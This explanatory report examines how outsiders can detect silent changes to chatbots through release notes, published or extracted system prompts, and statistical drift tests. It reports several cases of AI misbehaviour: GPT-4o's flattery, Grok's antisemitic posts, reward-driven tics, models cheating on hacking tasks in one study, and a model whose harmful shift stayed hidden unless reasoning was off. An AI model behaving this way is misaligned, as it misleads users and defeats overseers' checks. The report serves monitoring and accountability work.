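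In the ChatGPT notes for the August 6 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI promised "more reliable facts" and "more focused answers". Its blog post from the same day, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), opens with much the same wording. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* gives more exact figures. On questions about finance, medicine and law, 68% fewer of the updated Sol's answers contained a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and 62% fewer of Luna's did. The figures suggest that free users, who were moving from GPT-5.5 Instant to Luna, would get more accurate answers. They are less useful to subscribers who already had GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI compared the update with GPT-5.5 Instant rather than the previous Sol.

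The update also left two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use under one name. OpenAI changed the model in ordinary chats but not in Codex or in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. OpenAI disclosed this in the last lines of the note, and a user who hadn't read them might have mistaken the difference in Sol's behavior for a fault.

#### Edits to old entries

OpenAI sometimes revises its notes after publishing them. A comparison of the page's June and August 2026 versions shows that OpenAI removed a stray comma from the o4-mini entry and fixed a clumsy phrase in an entry about Codex, without marking either edit. These corrections are harmless, but they mean an entry's date doesn't prove when OpenAI wrote the text. For example, the entry for the GPT-4o rollback is dated April 29, 2025, but links to a postmortem that OpenAI published three days later. A GitHub repository like xAI's would have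 recorded each edit with its own date.

### The o4-mini update that became public when it failed

On June 6, 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it was already withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot meant to improve the length of the model's answers. Neither page has an entry for the snapshot's release.

That omission seems to conflict with the promise. Users can see when answers become longer or shorter, so OpenAI can't have thought the change too small to notice. If the snapshot had worked as intended, the public might never have heard of it. OpenAI may have released other snapshots without a note and kept them because nothing went wrong, but outsiders can't count them.

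The rollback note is a single sentence and leaves the seriousness of the problem unclear. OpenAI didn't specify what kind of content its tools had flagged, how large the increase was or how many people had used the snapshot. The model may have been producing more harmful material. But if the update made answers longer, each one contained more text that could set off a filter, and flags could have risen without the model becoming more harmful. OpenAI wrote only that it wanted to "improve" the length, so readers can't tell whether it was aiming for longer answers.

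The case counts in OpenAI's favour in one respect, because the company found the problem within days through its own monitoring and told users why it was withdrawing the update. In April, users' complaints had made the sycophancy problem public before OpenAI acted.

### When emotional messages went to another model

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Its example was a conversation in which its system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI didn't add an entry to either set of release notes when it started redirecting conversations. Later that month, users found that a model they had not chosen was answering their emotional messages.

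When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it removed GPT-4o from the menu, then restored it for all paying users on August 12. Some subscribers had deliberately gone back to GPT-4o because they preferred its manner, and they could now get an answer from a different model mid-conversation.

On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He said it could switch models, message by message, when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. That was broader than the blog post's example of acute distress, because "emotional topics" could also cover a person grieving for a parent or writing fondly to the chatbot. Users who had read the blog post closely would have known that a router was coming but could have thought it would never affect them.

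Turley also said that ChatGPT would identify the active model if a user asked. This is a weak form of notice, because people who don't suspect a switch have little reason to ask.

OpenAI first mentioned the routing in its release notes on October 3, when it was already changing it. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. It would now send sensitive messages from people using automatic selection or a non-reasoning model to GPT-5 Instant, which could answer more quickly. OpenAI cited the blog post and used the post's example of acute distress, not Turley's wider description.

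A user who writes to one model and gets a reply from another sees behaviour change, and would look in the release notes for an explanation. OpenAI could still argue that it kept its promise. It had promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, and a router can send a message to a different model without any model changing. It had also described the plan in advance, which it didn't do for the o4-mini snapshot.

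OpenAI has explained a similar change clearly. In April 2026, it introduced "Fast answers", which gives quick replies to common factual questions. The same day, it explained which questions would qualify, warned that these replies would not use memory or past chats, and told users how to turn the feature off. The safety routing is still in place, but OpenAI has described it in less detail in the notes. On September 14, 2026, it told Plus and Pro subscribers that it was ending automatic switching from Instant to Thinking. It added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", but didn't explain which purposes.

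A full list of triggers might help people get around the safeguard. OpenAI could avoid that problem by putting a short notice beside each answer that came from a different model.

### Twenty-five days of shorter thinking

In September 2025, OpenAI began letting subscribers choose how long GPT-5 thinks. Plus and Business users could pick Standard or Extended, and Pro users also had Light and Heavy. OpenAI changed the default for Plus subscribers from Extended to Standard because some people found the answers slow. It announced the shorter default the day it took effect and told users how to switch back.

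OpenAI next cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10, 2026, but did not disclose this until it published a note on February 4. The cuts were deliberate for Standard and Light and accidental for Extended. In the same note, OpenAI disclosed that it had made another small reduction to Standard on February 3.

For 25 days, the Extended setting gave users less thinking than it had before. These users were also the most likely to be harmed by the mistake, since OpenAI recommends longer reasoning for questions where depth and accuracy matter more. OpenAI didn't explain how it discovered the error. If OpenAI learned of the error only in February, it could not have announced it in January.

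The cut to Standard is harder to excuse because OpenAI made it on purpose. Standard was the default, so the cut affected everyone who used the Thinking model without changing the setting. OpenAI could have mentioned it in the ChatGPT notes, where it posted entries on eight other dates between January 10 and February 4, including the one about GPT-5.2 Instant's more conversational personality.

OpenAI restored only Extended, though its February note could easily have left readers thinking that everything was back to normal. Standard stayed below its early January level after two reductions, and OpenAI didn't disclose the size of either. But it gave exact figures for an improvement sixteen days after the note, when it announced that the Thinking model could now handle 256,000 tokens at once instead of 196,000.

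OpenAI added that it "periodically" adjusts the default thinking time as it experiments with the balance between speed and quality. Publishing a note for every experiment on a small group of users would be impractical, but publishing one for each new default for everyone would not. Since February, neither page has recorded another such change to an existing model. OpenAI may have stopped making these changes, or it may have gone back to making them without a note.

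Users who want to check for themselves also have to keep track of changes to ChatGPT's thinking settings. In June 2026, OpenAI renamed Standard to "Medium", Extended to "High" and Heavy to "Extra High", removed Light, and published a list matching the old names to the new ones. Two months later, it added a slider to ChatGPT for choosing how much thought goes into an answer.

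## Has reading published prompts ever caught a harmful change?

Reading a published prompt has given outsiders early warning of a worrying change only once, in July 2025. xAI later blamed the harm that followed on other instructions, which it hadn't published. In most incidents, users noticed strange or poor answers before anyone outside the company had read about the change. Published text has been more useful afterwards, for working out why a chatbot changed.

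The table compares twelve changes by how people found out about them.

| Date of change | What changed | Was it public? | Who noticed first, and how | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An edit to Grok's prompt shielded Musk and Trump | No, but users could extract the prompt | Users, by reading the prompt | Not known |
| April 24, 2025 | Retraining made GPT-4o flatter users | Only in a vague release note | Users, from its answers | Days |
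| May 14, 2025 | An edit to Grok's prompt brought up "white genocide" | No | Users, from its answers | Same day |
| By June 6, 2025 | OpenAI released a new o4-mini snapshot | No | OpenAI, from automated monitoring | Less than a week |
| July 6, 2025 | xAI allowed Grok "politically incorrect" claims | Yes | Journalists, by reading GitHub | 35 hours at most |
| July 7, 2025 | Old instructions got back into Grok's prompt | No | Users and xAI staff, from its posts | Hours |
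| September 2025 | ChatGPT's router redirected emotional messages | Only as a plan in a blog post | Users, from the switch of model | Not known |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins more often | No | Users and an OpenAI researcher, from its answers | Weeks |
| January 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2's Extended setting got less thinking time | No | Not known | 25 days until OpenAI disclosed it |
| March 4, 2026 | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort | Yes, in a notice to users | Users, from worse results | Soon after |
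| March 26, 2026 | A bug erased Claude Code's earlier reasoning | No | Users, from its forgetfulness | Fixed after 15 days |
| April 16, 2026 | Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's messages | No | Anthropic staff, by testing the prompt line by line | Four days |

Users noticed seven of the twelve changes in the table from the chatbot's behaviour, in two cases at about the same time as company staff. People spotted the change first in the prompt's text in only two cases, both involving Grok, and xAI had published the text in only one of those cases. The table leaves out any change that a company quietly corrected after a reader complained, so it may understate how often careful readers catch harmful changes.

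### The warning of July 2025

xAI added the two politically charged lines to Grok's public prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, July 6, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. By 6 a.m. on Tuesday, Political Wire's *Musk’s AI Model Updated to Be More ‘Politically Incorrect’* (2025) was already quoting The Verge's article. The old instructions that xAI later blamed had gone live about four hours earlier, and xAI didn't pause the bot until that evening. Anyone following the news therefore had about twelve hours' notice that xAI had changed how Grok handled politics.

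Grok's answers were also a sign. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The new lines helped to explain such answers, and a reader could have predicted a shift to the right from the wording alone, but praise for Hitler went much further. The Verge had mentioned that xAI might also have made unpublished changes, and a few days later xAI disclosed that it had.

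Anthropic left the rules about emotional dependence out of Fable 5.1's prompt. This may be another early warning, but there is no public evidence yet that the model encourages dependence.

### The Claude Code regression of March and April 2026

Claude Code is a better test of what readers could have caught, because Anthropic later explained in detail what had gone wrong. The company began investigating complaints in early March and published its postmortem on April 23. It had found three separate faults, which affected Claude Code, Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents.

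#### The lower effort default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the model's reasoning effort in Claude Code to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks, so on March 4 Anthropic made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality.

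Anthropic explained this change in a dialog box inside Claude Code. After people complained, it added startup notices and a control for choosing the effort level, but most users stayed on medium effort. Even a notice inside the product didn't reach everyone. When Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, discussed the change on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny, one user replied that they had learned of it only when the quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

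#### The bug that erased Claude's reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation at each turn, including its earlier reasoning, so that the model has a record of why it made a particular edit. To save time and money, Anthropic caches recently processed text and drops it after a period of inactivity. On March 26 it shipped a change for sessions idle for more than an hour. Because the cached text would be gone by then, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to reduce the text it had to reprocess, and then go back to sending everything.

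Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, the software cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn after that. If someone sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working, but repeated itself and chose odd tools. The requests also stopped matching the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowance faster than expected.

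The bug affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Reviews and tests missed it partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard for staff to reproduce. One, on message queuing, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

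Willison had 11 idle sessions open when the postmortem came out, and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones, although Anthropic called them a corner case.

#### The 25-word limit

Anthropic knew before releasing Opus 4.7 that the model tended to be wordy, so it added the 25-word limit to Claude Code's prompt on April 16, the day of the release. The limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

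When staff later tested the prompt line by line, they found the 3% drop in both Opus models, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. InfoQ (2026) explains that the pre-release tests were too narrow to detect such a small drop. Users would have struggled to isolate the cause because Anthropic added the line on the same day it released a new model.

#### From complaints to causes

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD. On April 2, Laurenzo posted a report on Claude Code's GitHub page that called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The report drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Laurenzo had analysed the logs of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, the main findings were that Claude had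 gone from researching a problem before editing code to editing first, and that it was reasoning less deeply.

Cherny disputed part of this. Laurenzo had estimated that the depth of thinking was already down about 67% in late February. Cherny pointed out that Claude Code had started hiding the model's reasoning from users, so the saved logs could make it look as if Claude had stopped thinking. But Cherny acknowledged two real changes. On February 9, Anthropic had begun letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to think, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

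None of the three faults in the postmortem began before March 4, so they can't explain a decline in February. That decline may have come from the February 9 change, from the missing text in the logs, or from both. Laurenzo's description of Claude's behaviour in the following weeks fits the postmortem better.

Other outside measurements varied widely. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Those two figures are nearly the same, so they are weak evidence about whether quality declined suddenly that spring.

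Users' feedback and reproducible examples led Anthropic to the faults, and it promised several changes:

- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Staff will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will keep checking the effect of individual lines.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
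- Changes that might make Claude less intelligent will go through a waiting period and then reach users gradually.
- A new account on X, with matching threads on GitHub, will explain product decisions.

It also built tools that make prompt changes easier for its own staff to audit. It didn't promise to publish the prompt.

### Would publishing the 25-word limit have helped?

Publishing Claude Code's prompt couldn't have exposed the caching bug, which was in the software. People could have read the length limit, but they probably wouldn't have recognized it as harmful, since Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem for weeks.

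At least one outsider read very similar instructions in advance. On March 31, Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code, which a spokesperson blamed on human error, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A blog post, *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, noted that the versions for Anthropic's employees set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for responses. The post reported that these limits had cut Claude's output by about 1.2%, and suggested that readers add similar ones to their own instructions. This was sensible advice for saving money, and nothing in the limits' wording suggested that they might make Claude worse at programming.

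Anthropic also asked for brevity that April in the prompt for Claude's chat app, which it published. On April 18, while the stricter limit was still active in Claude Code, Willison pointed out the chat prompt's new instruction to keep responses "focused and concise". There is no evidence that the chat instruction did harm. A reader who saw both lines could not have told from the wording which, if either, was a problem.

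Publishing the prompt could still have shortened the search for a cause. People who disliked Claude Code's results after April 16 could have compared its answers with and without the new line, much as Anthropic's staff did. With a good set of tests, they wouldn't have needed to predict the line's effect from its wording.

### Why did OpenAI tell Codex not to mention goblins?

A published prompt can reveal a problem that the developer already knows about. In April 2026, readers of the open-source code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, found that OpenAI had told GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Willison (2026) posted the line on April 28. It appeared twice in the instructions, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

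Readers quickly guessed what the line was for. Companies usually keep system prompts short, so Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, assumed that the model would mention goblins a lot without it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces his post. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his old chats with agents running on GPT-5.5 and found the word "goblin" several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, told Roth that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the line.

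On April 29, a day after the line attracted attention, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirmed that the instruction was real and explained the habit. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked that the check include them. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch. OpenAI didn't find this alarming, but it and some users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

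OpenAI then found that two-thirds of the goblin mentions were in responses to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, although that setting produced only 2.5% of all responses. Goblins were mentioned almost 80 times as often per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

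OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, but the habit spread to other answers. Some text the model wrote during training probably went back into later training data, which would have made it more likely to use the words. OpenAI dropped the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Staff noticed the mentions of goblins when they tested the model in Codex, and added the instruction to suppress them.

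OpenAI and some users had known about the goblins for months, so the public line wasn't the first warning, although many people first heard of the habit because of it. But the line let outsiders infer a fault in the model from OpenAI's attempt to patch it, check this against old chats and get an explanation from the company. Readers can look for other faults in the same way, because companies seldom forbid something so specific unless a model has been doing it.

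Reading the prompt for the Nerdy personality would have been less useful, because the parts OpenAI later quoted call for "playful use of language" and don't mention creatures. As with the April 2025 sycophancy, the cause was a training reward.

Because Codex's code is open, users could also test the line's effect. OpenAI's explanation included a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, so users could compare the answers. Two days after posting the goblin line, Willison described other prompts in the repository, which Codex automatically inserts at the end of a turn when it is working toward a user's goal. Anthropic's archive omits such text. But OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so people can read these instructions only for Codex.

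### Can published text expose a false explanation?

Outsiders have used published text to challenge companies' accounts of their chatbots, but they have rarely been able to prove an account false. The best example is The New York Times' test of Grok, which Musk had said was committed to "political neutrality", according to The Decoder. The newspaper reran Grok's old prompts and showed that xAI's instructions had moved Grok's answers to the right. Without the archived prompts, it would have had to rely on whatever old answers people had saved.

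The archive provided weaker evidence about the cause of the antisemitic posts. Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reported that on July 8, 2025, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that xAI had just deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, and suggested that it might have caused the posts. The deletion showed that someone at xAI thought the line was worth removing that day, but xAI later blamed other lines, and the archive was too incomplete to show which explanation was right.

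People can also blame visible changes for problems that have several causes. When Cherny answered Laurenzo in early April 2026, medium effort was still the default, so the caching bug must still have been active. Cherny discussed the effort setting and the February change, which Anthropic knew about, but not the bug, which it had yet to confirm. Nolan reports that Anthropic executives at first attributed the poor performance to changes that they said the company had announced in its public changelog. That explanation was incomplete, and no release note could have shown this before Anthropic found the bug.

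The length limit was different because Anthropic added it on purpose. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists more than 30 changes to Claude Code for April 16, including a new way to sort a menu and a fix for feedback surveys that appeared one after another, but it doesn't mention the limit.

Published text is even less help with a company's motives. Some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered the effort setting because it was short of computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. Both explanations could be true, since less thinking gives faster answers and uses less computing power. Readers can't tell from a prompt or a release note which reason mattered most to the people who made the decision.

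Sometimes people find an explanation in text that has been public for months. In January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported that xAI had last updated Grok's public safety guidelines two months earlier. The guidelines' highest priority was a ban on sexual material involving children, but they also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. A reader could have taken that phrase as an attempt to prevent needless refusals until the scandal made it evidence against xAI.

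### Prompts that users extract

The clearest case of readers catching a harmful instruction involved a prompt that xAI hadn't published. In February 2025, Grok users found the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump, and xAI withdrew it. The problem was easy to recognize because the instruction stated its purpose openly, unlike the Claude Code length limit.

By June 2026, nearly 44,000 GitHub users had starred one collection of extracted prompts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and others, according to SkillRank's *system_prompts_leaks*. Such collections can show how much a company leaves out of what it publishes. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 169 lines of system prompt and 851 lines about tools in the text visible while Claude Code runs. If Anthropic had published only the system prompt, people would have seen about a sixth of those lines.

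The reliability of an extracted prompt depends on how someone got it. People can copy Claude Code's prompts directly from the program, but with most chatbots they have to ask the model, which may invent an answer. Ars Technica warned in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* that language models try to give whatever answer will satisfy the user, and that the answer can change with the wording of the question. An invented prompt could therefore seem to confirm a user's suspicions. If several new chats produce the same text, it is less likely to be invented.

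Even a genuine copy may be incomplete. gentic.news reported that one project had found 41 Claude Code prompts missing from Piebald's collection. Software also fills in some details when a session starts, so Piebald's text can differ slightly from what a user's model receives.

Extracts go out of date quickly too. Anthropic's changelog lists ten versions of Claude Code between April 10 and April 18, 2026. A copy of the prompt made on April 15 would have missed the length limit, and one made on April 17 would have been wrong about the limit by April 20. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had cut 80 percent of the prompt by July, so most of the text extracted that spring no longer applied.

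## Can outsiders detect a change by testing the chatbot themselves?

Outsiders can detect very small changes to a model by testing it repeatedly, sometimes for less than a dollar a year. But the cheapest tests work only through the API, and they show that a model has changed but not whether users are worse off. To tell whether a chatbot has become more flattering or more careless, testers have to score thousands of answers, and they can't easily collect that many from an app such as ChatGPT.

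### How repeated testing works

A tester writes a fixed set of questions, asks each one many times, scores the answers by a rule chosen in advance, and repeats the process later. Each question has to be asked many times because chatbot answers are partly random, so they can vary in quality even when the model hasn't changed. A statistical test then shows whether the two sets of scores differ by more than chance would explain.

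A tester checking for sycophancy, for example, might have a simulated user insist on 100 false claims and count how often the chatbot gives in. Few people can read thousands of answers, so testers often use another language model as a judge to score them. The judge will make mistakes, but Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that these mostly cancel out if the same judge scores the answers from before and after a change. If the judge is a commercial model, it may change too, so a careful tester keeps the old answers and rescores them alongside the new ones.

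Kaplan also recommends a null test, comparing two batches of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero. If it isn't, the tester knows how large a difference noise alone can produce.

### How many answers does a tester need?

Suppose a chatbot answers well 70% of the time before an update and 67% afterwards, a fall similar to the 3% drop that Anthropic traced to Claude Code's length limit. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (80% power). The number of answers needed from each version is:

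n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ (0.70 − 0.67)² ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle part measures how much the scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall one-third as large takes about nine times as many answers.

Testers need many trials to detect rare but serious replies. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one reply out of 1,000, the chance that n trials all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. Seeing one such reply doesn't show that an update caused it, and establishing that the rate has doubled takes far more trials.

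| What the tester wants to detect | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| A fall from 70% to 60% | About 350 per version |
| A fall from 70% to 67% | About 3,750 per version |
| A fall from 70% to 69% | About 33,300 per version |
| At least one reply of a kind that occurs once in 1,000, with 95% probability | About 3,000 |
| A rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 | About 23,500 per version |

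These figures assume the trials are independent. Rewording a question six times doesn't give six independent trials, because a model that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Asking 100 questions 38 times each gives 3,800 answers, which is enough to show a change on those questions but is weaker evidence about other questions. Testers can gain precision by comparing the two versions question by question, since some questions are hard for both. Kaplan compared versions this way and reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points with a modest number of questions.

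Kaplan tried the method on two small open models after training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more likely to comply with dangerous requests, but a single score averaged over all the behaviours would not have shown the change. Scoring each behaviour separately, however, can produce false alarms. Someone who checks 20 behaviours at the 5% level should expect one even if nothing has changed.

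One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its medical training data was harmful. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful data grew. Larger commercial models may not work this way, but if they do, a fault could stay hidden until a company reduces the default reasoning effort, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in early 2026. Testers therefore need to record the reasoning setting and, ideally, test at more than one setting.

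### What did the 2023 study of ChatGPT's drift measure?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also stopped showing its working, although the prompt asked for it, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four.

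In the first version of the study, every number in this test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. Because the original test used only primes, this change looked like a collapse in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that routine retraining alters a model's behaviour much more than its capabilities, and that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

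Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the percentages above come from that balanced test. A model that called every number composite would score 50%, so GPT-4's June result was no better than guessing. Its March score of 84.0% seems to contradict the critics' conclusion that all the versions were equally bad. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, so more than half would have been even and easy to rule out as primes. Narayanan and Kapoor made theirs by multiplying pairs of primes, and they excluded any number with a factor below 30.

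Chen and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4's code ran exactly as delivered. The June version tended to add extra text around the code, which kept it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining. The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less to users, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in either can ruin a working product. GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 was also a change in behaviour, since the model could presumably still recognize a bad business plan but praised bad plans anyway.

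OpenAI had labelled the two versions in the 2023 study by date and offered both, so the study didn't uncover a secret change. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project closer to real monitoring, which put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, some daily and others monthly. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts the project found were below 5%.

### Is an API still serving the same model?

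Some methods check only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, without scoring the answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent an API 25 prompts, each containing the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. They compared these with continuations from a reference, which could be the original model or the same API at an earlier date.

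Their test counts the positions at which two continuations of the same prompt have the same token. If both batches come from one model, continuations should match across the batches as often as they do within each batch. The distance between the batches is the average number of matches within the first, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If continuations match at 12 positions on average within each batch but only 9 across the two, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the tester can shuffle the continuations between the batches many times and recalculate the distance each time.

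Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, for example by storing the weights less precisely, which saves money. The test had a 77.4% chance of detecting a typical alteration. They then checked 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) run by nine companies for Meta's Llama models. The output of eleven endpoints differed from that of the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

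OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT or Claude, so outsiders need saved answers or another source for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked unofficial resellers against the official APIs and found that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" gave measurably different output from the official versions. A reseller could pass this test and still be dishonest, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sends.

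*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes using only the letter "x" as a prompt. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs return the highest of these. The researchers asked for one token per request and compared the average probabilities from two periods. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so this method also uses shuffling.

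To compare methods, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. In the table, an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of the alterations were deliberately tiny, which helps explain why Model Equality Testing did poorly.

| Method | What the tester collects | Accuracy | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra test | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
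| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The same team sampled 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. One was at xAI, on Grok 4, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI's endpoints included dated versions, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which customers expect to stay the same. The result is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't change dated versions, but it doesn't apply to ChatGPT, where OpenAI updates models without changing their names. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and one other didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

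Many APIs don't support this method. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, returned probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, gets around this by using prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. On its least random setting, a model starts its reply to most prompts the same way every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can stop the switching. To find such prompts, the tester sends random ones three times each and keeps any that get different answers. The researchers tried this approach on 131 endpoints, and it costs about one-thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the output.

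Such monitoring might have helped in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, so a similar share of test requests would have run into them. But a harmless software upgrade can set off the same alarm, so an alarm is mainly a reason to run slower tests of behaviour and to check whether the company has announced a change.

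### How can testers use published prompts?

If a company publishes its prompts, outsiders can also test a possible cause, as The New York Times did with Grok's old prompts. Anthropic's archive offers an even cleaner comparison. Haiku 4.5 kept the same model ID when its prompt changed between January and November 2026, so a tester can hold the model constant and vary only the text. The steps are:

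1. Copy both prompts and make a diff. Willison's Git version of the archive makes this easy.
2. Fill any slots, such as the date, with the same text in both prompts. Use one API model, reasoning setting and set of tools throughout.
3. Write the questions and scoring rule before seeing any answers. Base some questions on the diff and others on unrelated subjects, to catch side effects.
4. Run the old prompt twice, as a null test.
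5. Run the old and new prompts in random order during the same hours, so that any unannounced change to the API affects both equally.
6. If the results differ, remove each added line from the new prompt in turn, and restore each deleted line in turn. Check any suspicious line again with fresh questions.

Testing the changed lines one at a time can take a lot of work. If ten lines changed and each variant needs 3,750 answers, the tester must collect 37,500 more answers. Ten comparisons at the 5% level also carry roughly a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. And the method may miss lines that do harm only in combination, which is one possible explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts.

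*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows why it is worth running prompts as well as reading them. In the experiment, 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks under three prompts: one without a rule against cheating, one that forbade it, and one that also listed banned behaviour and threatened failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% without the rule to 8.5% under the strictest prompt. However, four models cheated more when instructions against cheating were added, which nobody could have predicted from the wording. The 1,518 runs amount to one attempt per model, task and prompt, so the increase in a single model may rest on only a few runs and is much less well supported than the overall fall.

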